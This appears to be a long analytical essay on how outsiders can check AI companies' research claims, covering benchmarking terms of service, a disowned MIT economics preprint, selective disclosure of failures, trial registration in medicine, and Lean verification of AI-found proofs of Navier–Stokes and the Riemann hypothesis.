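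### Terms of service that restrict benchmarking

Most people who test a commercial model have never negotiated with its maker. They open an account and accept the terms of service. These terms don't usually make the model's answers secret, but a sufficiently broad restriction on use could rule out the test itself. (Safety evaluators who see a model before release usually sign separate contracts.)

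In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the terms of nine companies that offer their own models to developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. This was part of a larger study of whether outsiders can connect a company's published safety tests to the model it is serving. One researcher scored the companies on 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary developer access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When every company scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

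Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, but this figure depends on a generous reading of the contracts. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking, forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have clauses against using their services to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall count these because a company could plausibly apply them to benchmarking. But a university group that measures how often a model gets chemistry questions wrong isn't building a competing product. More accurately, one company forbids benchmarking outright and five have terms that might discourage it.

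Abraham and Bucknall's main example of enforcement is also weaker than it first appears. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among the concerns. But Anthropic told *WIRED* at the time that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. More recently, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra included health-benchmark scores for Claude models that OpenAI had measured itself. If even direct rivals test each other's models and publish the results, an academic probably faces little risk of a lawsuit.

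She may still hesitate, because companies decide which testing to tolerate, and a group that depends on a company's model for its other work has a reason to avoid tests the company might object to. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, open to researchers who publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company. Companies could achieve much the same by adding a sentence to their terms that permits testing and publication.

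Even with permission, a tester may not know which version of a system she has tested. Companies can change a model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the name customers use. DeepSeek, for example, offered a model called "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reached was the one described in its safety report. Only Anthropic identified the exact version it had evaluated, but some figures in its report came from other internal versions.

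Confidentiality about model versions affects whether a result can be reproduced more than whether it is correct. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and an outside group measures 90%. The company may have made a mistake, or the group may have tested a later version with different filters. Neither side can settle the matter from public information. The hosting company Replicate avoids this problem by labeling each version of a model with a code calculated from its contents and keeping old versions available. A company could do the same without publishing the model, but outsiders would have to trust it to report the code honestly.

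### A study of a company nobody could name

In November 2024, the same month that Epoch announced FrontierMath, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint titled "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation." It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that develops new materials. The company had supposedly given teams access to an AI materials-design tool at different times, in random order. Random order lets an economist compare teams that have the tool with similar teams still waiting for it, much as a medical trial compares patients on a drug with patients on a placebo.

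The preprint reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the company developed 17% more product prototypes. The most productive scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. The preprint also reported that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

Economists and journalists took the paper seriously. According to Futurism, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it, and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, called it "fantastic". The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

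On 16 May 2025, MIT disowned the paper in a statement titled *Assuring an accurate research record*. The university said that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the veracity of the research. The Decoder reports that MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to request the preprint's withdrawal and that he hadn't done so. MIT therefore asked the preprint server to withdraw it and notified the journal to which he had submitted the paper. He was no longer at MIT.

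The preprint never named the company, but this didn't look suspicious because companies often share internal data with economists only on condition of anonymity. They may not want competitors to know which tools they use or how productive their staff are. Outsiders can't tell whether Toner-Rodgers signed such an agreement, or even whether any company gave him the data.

If Toner-Rodgers had named the company, sceptics could have checked his story in an afternoon. They could have asked the press office whether the experiment had taken place, searched public patent records for the reported increase, and looked up how many materials scientists the company employed, since few American companies have a thousand. He was the sole author, so there was also no co-author to ask about the data.

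Because the company was unnamed, critics could ask only whether the account was plausible. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science approached Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor. He asked how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. The two economists couldn't resolve his doubts and took them to MIT. MIT released its statement about six months after the preprint appeared. The university's review took up part of that time, but the company's anonymity probably accounts for much of the time before anyone raised concerns.

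MIT's review was itself confidential. The university has published its conclusion but withheld its findings, citing student privacy, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong with the data. In a passage that Slashdot quotes, MIT said it spoke out because the paper was affecting discussions of AI and science even without formal publication. The conclusion was enough to make readers stop relying on the 44% figure, but it was much less useful to economists who wanted to know how to detect similar cases.

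A researcher can keep a company's name private without asking everyone to take the data on trust. She could give the name in confidence to a journal editor, who would independently ask the company whether it had supplied the data. Or a second researcher could sign the same NDA and rerun the analysis. Either way, someone other than the author would have confirmed that the company existed, without its name becoming public.

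### Isomorphic Labs and the missing method

Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs and is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has published results under its own name but kept the method secret. In February 2026 it released a technical report on its Drug Design Engine, a system that predicts how proteins and potential drugs fit together. The company says the system more than doubled the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, which it had developed with Google DeepMind, on a difficult test of how small molecules attach to unfamiliar proteins. It says the system also estimated how tightly molecules bind more accurately than the physics-based simulations that chemists normally use.

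The report gave these scores but not the system's design, training data or code. Its readers had signed no confidentiality agreement and could discuss it freely, but they had little to examine. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, told *Nature* that the system was a major advance, but that outsiders knew nothing of the details.

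Other scientists could compare the reported scores with those of programs that had taken the same public tests, and see that the improvement would be large if it was real. But they couldn't run the system on their own proteins. They also couldn't tell whether the improvement came from a new idea, more computing power or private data, which matters a great deal to anyone trying to build an open equivalent. And they had to trust that the company had kept the test answers, and close relatives of them, out of the training data. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised the same worry, but in this case there was no holdout set to help answer it.

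Isomorphic has a good reason for secrecy. It earns its money from drugs and partnerships with pharmaceutical companies, and a competitor could use a published method against it almost immediately. Patents would give it limited protection, because it would have to describe the invention and then prove that a rival was secretly using it. The drugs will also face independent checks. Laboratory experiments and clinical trials should reveal a bad molecule, whether or not anyone has read the code. But those checks take years, and a successful drug wouldn't show how much the AI contributed.

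More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code. Google DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use, and academic groups could then test the program on their own problems. Isomorphic published the 2026 report itself, so no journal could ask it to disclose more.

Isomorphic could let outsiders check its system's accuracy without revealing the method. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked research groups to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2's accuracy there in late 2020, about eight months before it published the full method. A similar blind test, using molecules whose binding only the organisers had measured, would show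 whether Isomorphic's system is as accurate as reported.

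## What a disclosed success shows when failures stay confidential

In a contest such as CASP, assessors score a group's bad predictions along with its good ones, but a company reporting on its own research can release its successes and keep its failures confidential. This selective disclosure can mislead readers even when every published figure is accurate. How much it misleads them depends on whether they can check each success directly.

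### The arithmetic of hidden failures

Suppose a company's model proposes 100 additives that might make a battery electrolyte conduct better, and ten of them do. The laboratory tests each additive once. A good additive passes 80% of the time (the test's power), and a useless one passes 5% of the time (its false-positive rate). On average, eight of the ten good additives pass, along with 4.5 of the 90 useless ones. If the company announces every additive that passed, 4.5 of its 12.5 announcements, or 36%, are wrong.

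Many readers would have guessed 5%. But that is the share of useless additives that pass, and a reader needs the share of passing additives that are useless. If a fraction p of the hypotheses are true, the share of wrong announcements is 0.05(1 − p) / [0.05(1 − p) + 0.8p], which changes greatly with p:

| Good additives out of 100 | True successes | False successes | Share of announcements that are wrong |
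|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 86% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 54% |
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 25 | 20 | 3.75 | 16% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 6% |

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, made this kind of reasoning famous in 2005 with a paper arguing that most published research findings are false.

Publishing the failures would help readers judge how far to trust the announcements. If a test passes 80% of additives that work and 5% of those that don't, twelve successes could come from testing 15 additives that all work or 240 that are all useless. The company can tell which happened because it knows how many additives it tested, but someone who sees only the twelve announcements can't.

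Outsiders can make up for much of this by repeating the announced tests. If an independent laboratory retested the 12.5 successes, about 6.4 good additives and 0.2 useless ones would pass again, and the share of successes that were useless would fall from 36% to about 3%. But the laboratory would need samples or the recipe, and a contract that let it publish.

A company can also test one false idea repeatedly until it passes. After 14 independent tests, a useless additive has a slightly better than even chance of having passed at least once. AI experiments make this easy, because a researcher can change a prompt and rerun the test in seconds. For *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. The results ranged from strong anchoring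 to strong reverse anchoring, depending on the model, the prompt and other settings. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their results as a robust finding.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates how much this kind of selection can distort a ranking. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site also produced gains, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

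### When outsiders can check each success

When anyone can check a result directly, hidden failures give no reason to doubt it. A valid proof is valid whether it was the model's first attempt or its thousandth. For such results, the false-positive rate in the formula above is almost zero instead of 5%, so the share of announcements that are wrong is also almost zero, however few of the problems the model could solve.

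The failures still matter for estimating how often the system succeeds. A company that announces ten solved problems may have tried ten or 1,000, so its success rate could be 100% or 1%. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing power or the human help behind their successes. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results that each cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving.

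Adamczewski and Bloom's own records show how misleading the cost of a success can be. Besides their main benchmark run, they gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts at the 68 Erdős problems, often with larger budgets. Altogether it solved five. The cheapest successful attempt at each of the five cost between $47 and $617, and these attempts cost less than $1,600 in total. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, about $44,000 per solved problem, and 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems produced nothing. A company with the same records could truthfully have announced five solutions for under $1,600, including one to a problem that Erdős posed in 1931.

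Disclosed totals also need careful reading. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits the agent with solving four open ones autonomously. Another count from the study is 13 out of 700, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating as a success rate, because the 13 include answers the system found in existing literature and the 700 were simply the problems a database listed as open. Still, readers who know about the 700 are much better informed than those who have heard only about the four. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a public database of AI attempts at Erdős problems put the success rate at 1–2% in early 2026, while the successes were going viral.

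Companies find it harder to hide how many problems there were when someone else sets them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at all ten problems in the first round of First Proof. Readers knew there were ten, so they would have noticed if OpenAI had submitted only its best answers.

### Evidence from medicine

No regulator collects the results of AI companies' failed experiments, so nobody can measure how many go unreported. Researchers can measure this for drug trials because a company seeking approval for a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including unpublished ones.

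In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants with the published articles. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive outcome. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, looked successful. The FDA considered only 51% of the 74 trials positive. The published trials also overstated the drugs' average effect by 32%.

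Some of the missing trials had appeared in articles that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that nine remained completely unpublished. But only 12% of the articles that combined trials examined whether the drug worked better than a placebo, so a reader could rarely have learned from them that a trial had failed.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journal articles agreed with the FDA's conclusions for all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with about a tenth of the negative trials in the older group. The overstatement of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. But for one drug, vilazodone, journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative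 ones.

These comparisons show which results went missing, but not why. Ordinary publication bias occurs without a contract, when researchers don't write up a disappointing result or a journal rejects it. A contractual restriction gives a company power over researchers who do want to publish. In 2000, for example, the company Immune Response filed a $7 million legal action against the University of California, San Francisco, after researchers there published negative findings about its experimental AIDS vaccine.

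Michelle Mello and colleagues (2005) asked the administrators who negotiate trial contracts at 122 US medical schools which clauses they would accept. Psychiatric News' *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* reports that 107 took part. More than 85% would refuse to let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether results should be published. But half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 41% would accept a clause forbidding researchers to share the data with third parties after the trial. Such a clause would let a researcher publish her conclusion without giving outsiders the data they need to check it. The survey recorded what administrators considered acceptable, which may differ from what they signed.

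For *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues obtained 647 protocols, the detailed plans for trials, that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. All the trials had some industry involvement. Of the protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication, and 393 of those gave the company the right to block a manuscript or at least to review it. A right to review is much milder than a veto, but the wording was so vague that Kasenda and colleagues had to count the two together.

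Readers of the resulting articles rarely learned about these terms. Kasenda and colleagues could compare the protocol with a published article for 268 trials. In 197, the article didn't mention the agreement. In another 18, the article suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they liked, although the protocol gave the company a right to review or block publication.

In the same study, 39% of trials in which the company had a right to review or block publication had no published article by 2013, compared with 28% of trials whose protocol imposed no restriction. There were only 39 unrestricted trials, so the gap could easily be chance, and companies sponsored fewer of them, so the two groups also differed in other ways. Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask researchers whether companies had used their rights, and they say they cannot estimate how much the agreements affected publication.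 But more than a quarter of the unrestricted trials also went unpublished, so removing secrecy clauses from contracts would probably leave much of the problem in place.

Some companies barely publish at all. For *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) searched the medical database PubMed in January 2015 for work by Theranos, a blood-testing company widely covered in newspapers and business magazines. He found two articles with Theranos employees among their authors, both on unrelated subjects. He warned that such "stealth research" left readers unsure which evidence to trust. Months later *The Wall Street Journal* accused Theranos of fraud. One company can't show how common the practice is, so Ioannidis and colleagues then studied health start-ups valued at over $1 billion. MedCity News (2019) reports that they found 425 papers from these companies, only 34 of them highly cited. A company may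 see no reason to publish. *Voice is the New Blood* cites evidence that publishing has no effect on a start-up's valuation.

### Registering trials in advance

Medicine addresses this problem mainly by making researchers announce a trial before they know the result. An entry in a public register names the treatment and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that will decide whether the trial succeeded. Outsiders can then see if no results follow, or if the article emphasises a different measurement.

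Leading medical journals began to require trial registration in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post results, normally within a year of completion. The law doesn't cover earliest-stage drug trials or studies that only observe patients.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* finds that, among trials that supported FDA approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs, the share with results on the public register rose from 10% before the law to 100% after it. Before the law, 17 of 29 unsuccessful trials were either unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six afterwards. But the FDA approved all of these drugs, so their makers had already had to satisfy the agency.

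Compliance is worse across medicine as a whole. The FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers, and in March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, the agency's website lists no such fines in the last five years. Even with this weak enforcement, the register of trials lets the FDA identify which results are missing, which isn't possible in AI research.

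### Whether registration could work for AI research

An AI company could register a test by stating the model version, the problems, the number of attempts, the budget and what would count as success. Vaccaro has written a template for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents that covers exact prompts, limits on retries, rules for discarding answers and the history of any pilot tests. *Reproducibility* (2025) proposes that AI journals and conferences, which did not require registration at the time, begin to do so, though it acknowledges that registration can make projects longer and more stressful.

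Cheating would be easier in AI research than in medicine. A drug company can hardly treat 400 patients in secret before registering a trial, but an AI company could run an experiment overnight, see that it worked and register it in the morning. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie about their pilot tests, but she argues that a dated record at least makes lying riskier.

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro replies that cheap, quick experiments make it easier to keep searching until something works. Horton's objection is reasonable for experiments on public models, which a sceptic can rerun with different prompts, but it is much weaker for an unreleased model that only its maker can run.

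Companies may also object that a public registry would reveal their current projects to rivals. The registry could seal entries for a year, say, and then open all of them. If it opened an entry only when the company announced a success, the failures would stay hidden.

A more basic objection is that exploratory work has no protocol to register. Researchers who ask a model to look for promising conjectures don't know which ones it will work on or what it will find. If they had to register every idea first, they would fill the register with useless entries or stop trying odd ideas. Vaccaro asks only that researchers label exploratory work as such and, where it matters, confirm a surprising result in a separate registered study.

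The electrolyte company could do that fairly easily. It could search through additives however it liked, then register a single measurement of each promising one and have an independent laboratory make it on a fresh batch. The hidden failures would still matter. If only one additive in 100 was any good, about 28% of those that passed both tests would be useless, compared with 3% if ten in 100 were good. The company should therefore say how many it had screened.

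A proof doesn't need another study to confirm it, so the only missing information is the number of attempts. A company can supply that number afterwards if it keeps logs of its runs, but it would have to decide what counts as an attempt. If a model skims 10,000 problems, works for an hour on 500 of them and for a week on 50, the company could justify giving any of those numbers as the total it tried. It could publish all three, along with the amount of computing used at each stage, and still keep secret which problems its model failed to solve.

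## Discoveries from unreleased models: what a published proof settles

Two of the best-known mathematical results of 2026 came from AI models that their makers had not released. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Outsiders can confirm both proofs from public files without signing an NDA or using the models. They can learn much less from the files about how people and models found the proofs, which led to a bitter dispute in OpenAI's case.

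### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every mathematical statement is a type, roughly as "whole number" and "text" are types in an ordinary programming language. A proof of the statement is an object of that type. A model can produce the object by any means, including guesswork. Lean's core, a small program called the kernel, then checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, however persuasive the model's explanation.

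Length is therefore much less of an obstacle for a proof checker than for a human referee. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the model was formalising a known argument from a 1995 exposition. Nobody needs to read all 13 million lines to know that the theorem follows.

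People still have to check some things themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, recommends asking four questions about any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The first question needs human judgement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake, including a condition that nothing can satisfy, is more dangerous because it makes the statement trivially true, and a model can prove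 it in a few lines.

Some statements take much longer to check than others. To check Axiom Math's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematician would need to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In OpenAI's October release, he counted about 38 theorems whose accompanying Lean code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside the paper might easily have assumed so.

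A proof can also rest on a hidden assumption. If someone declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom in Lean, the kernel will accept a one-line "proof" of it. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so this is easy to catch. Most mathematics in Lean uses only three axioms, and any others on the list need an explanation. The three are, roughly, that equivalent statements are equal, that related objects can be treated as one, and that an element can be chosen from any non-empty collection.

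Compiling the code can require more hardware than a mathematician owns. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Borrowing the company's computer makes an outsider less independent, and the loan gives the company an opportunity to ask for an NDA.

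Lean's kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof even though it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed an old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report, and nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier.

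The episode is a good reason to run several up-to-date checkers, since a false proof would have to exploit a different bug in each. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. He writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

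### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Of the official problem's four versions, proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid develops a singularity even though its total energy stays finite. The theorem doesn't cover a fluid with no external force.

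OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's timeline. It began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions with a $1 million prize each. They decided to try the new model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

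The agents solved an easier problem first. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

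OpenAI announced the result on 8 September and released a written paper and the Lean code. Reporters on the company's press call had less information. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had described the proof but not yet published it, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had already posted preprints on related problems, along with Lean files that anyone could check. Once OpenAI's files were public, people could verify the theorem without relying on the company's description.

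As with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, however, OpenAI's Lean code doesn't guarantee everything in its paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they sometimes take different routes. One lemma concerns an operation, N⁻¹, that undoes a derivative in a certain direction. To bound m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5:

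Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁴

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁵

The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative. It was still strong enough for the final theorem, but the Lean check doesn't verify the paper's sharper bound. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong.

They also show how easily a written proof and its Lean version can differ. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that her own argument was sound. Someone who wants to reuse a lemma from OpenAI's paper should therefore check that lemma or use the version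 in the Lean code.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The zeta function encodes the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

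There was no paper, so the Lean code could not diverge from a written argument, which was the problem Bastounis and colleagues had found. Checking the statement was also unusually easy, because Alpöge had to prove a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that other people had written and specialists had vetted. It was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records checks made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out a quiet change to a definition. Nanoda accepted the full proof in less than half an hour.

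A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement certifying that the proof was correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several checkers written in different programming languages all accepted the proof. They read an export that contained only data, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered.

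Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, ran a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that nanoda examined the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. He also published his scripts and a log of the problems he encountered, so that others could repeat the work.

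None of these people had to rely on Anthropic's word or use the model that helped find the proof, so this is about as strong as independent verification of correctness gets.

### What the files leave out

A Lean proof doesn't have to record how it was produced, so readers depend on what the company and its staff choose to disclose about the model, the prompts, the human help, the failed attempts and the cost. OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about Navier–Stokes, including the number of agents, the hours and the general method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. The company also said that its agents had produced about 300 billion tokens (chunks of text) across all the problems, about 130 billion of them for Navier–Stokes. The other 170 billion or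 so went into the Euler problem and problems for which OpenAI announced no solution, which gives readers some idea of the unsuccessful work. The announcement described the prompts but didn't reproduce them.

The amount of human help was harder to establish. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that it had only given its model the problem statement. During the same call, he says, other OpenAI staff gave details that revealed a whole team had been working on the problem and had started the model on easier ones. OpenAI's published account also describes people choosing problems, moving agents and passing ideas between groups. The agents may well have supplied all the essential mathematics, but it would have been misleading to say that OpenAI had only given them the problem.

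In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) credits the Riemann proof to patient prompting of an unreleased Anthropic model. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites a description of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards a promising combination of ideas and that it then far outpaced him. A reader can't tell how to divide the credit from 17 million lines of code and would need the conversations, including those that led nowhere.

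One of Alpöge's statements also shows, in a small way, how unreliable an unchecked account can be. He first said he had released only Lean code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Häggström repeated the figure two days later. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge then called the number a joke; the real length was about 60,000 pages. The mistake did not affect the theorem, and no proof-checker could have caught it.

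Selective disclosure is less worrying when the problem was already famous. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of dangerously advanced AI, so a company could hardly have chosen it afterwards to make its model look good.

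Anthropic had disclosed more about an earlier result on the zeta function, which raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company, without releasing the model, disclosed that the work involved 650 unsuccessful ideas, two working sessions and 31 million tokens of output. OpenAI's agents used about 4,000 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes.

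### The dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's work

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had been working on singularities in fluids for about a year when OpenAI began its effort. By 22 August, they had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. Word of their progress had reached OpenAI, so Buckmaster announced their results just before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before the company's announcement. He questioned whether OpenAI had learned from their work which approach to take, and whether its models had used the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex.

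OpenAI denies accessing the pair's user data and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It considers an indirect benefit from de-identified data unlikely, but can't rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different. Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this.

The suspicion about the approach rests partly on its use of an external force. Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was approaching the problem that way, and that a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to find the approach within days. But versions C and D are part of the official problem, and OpenAI says it assigned all four versions to its agents. The central idea was already public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing the method of building singularities with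 an external force, and Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted efforts relied heavily on their work. OpenAI's agents could have found those papers without any leak. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted its effort, and it is unclear how much detail the rumour contained.

The dates also leave open the question about Codex. The pair had their Euler proof before OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August, so their drafts could in principle have been in the training data. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI about training and got no answer. OpenAI points out that its Euler theorem has no external force while the pair's does, and that the proofs differ significantly. These differences are good evidence against simple copying, but the model could have learned a useful technique from the drafts and still written a different proof.

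OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge "visibility into all of the prompts we used" and, later, a look at the proof. Buckmaster says OpenAI showed him one prompt, which its staff had written with Codex's help, and that he hadn't seen the proof when he made his statement. A full set of dated prompts would show whether and when anyone suggested the external-force method to the agents, but not what was in the model's training data.

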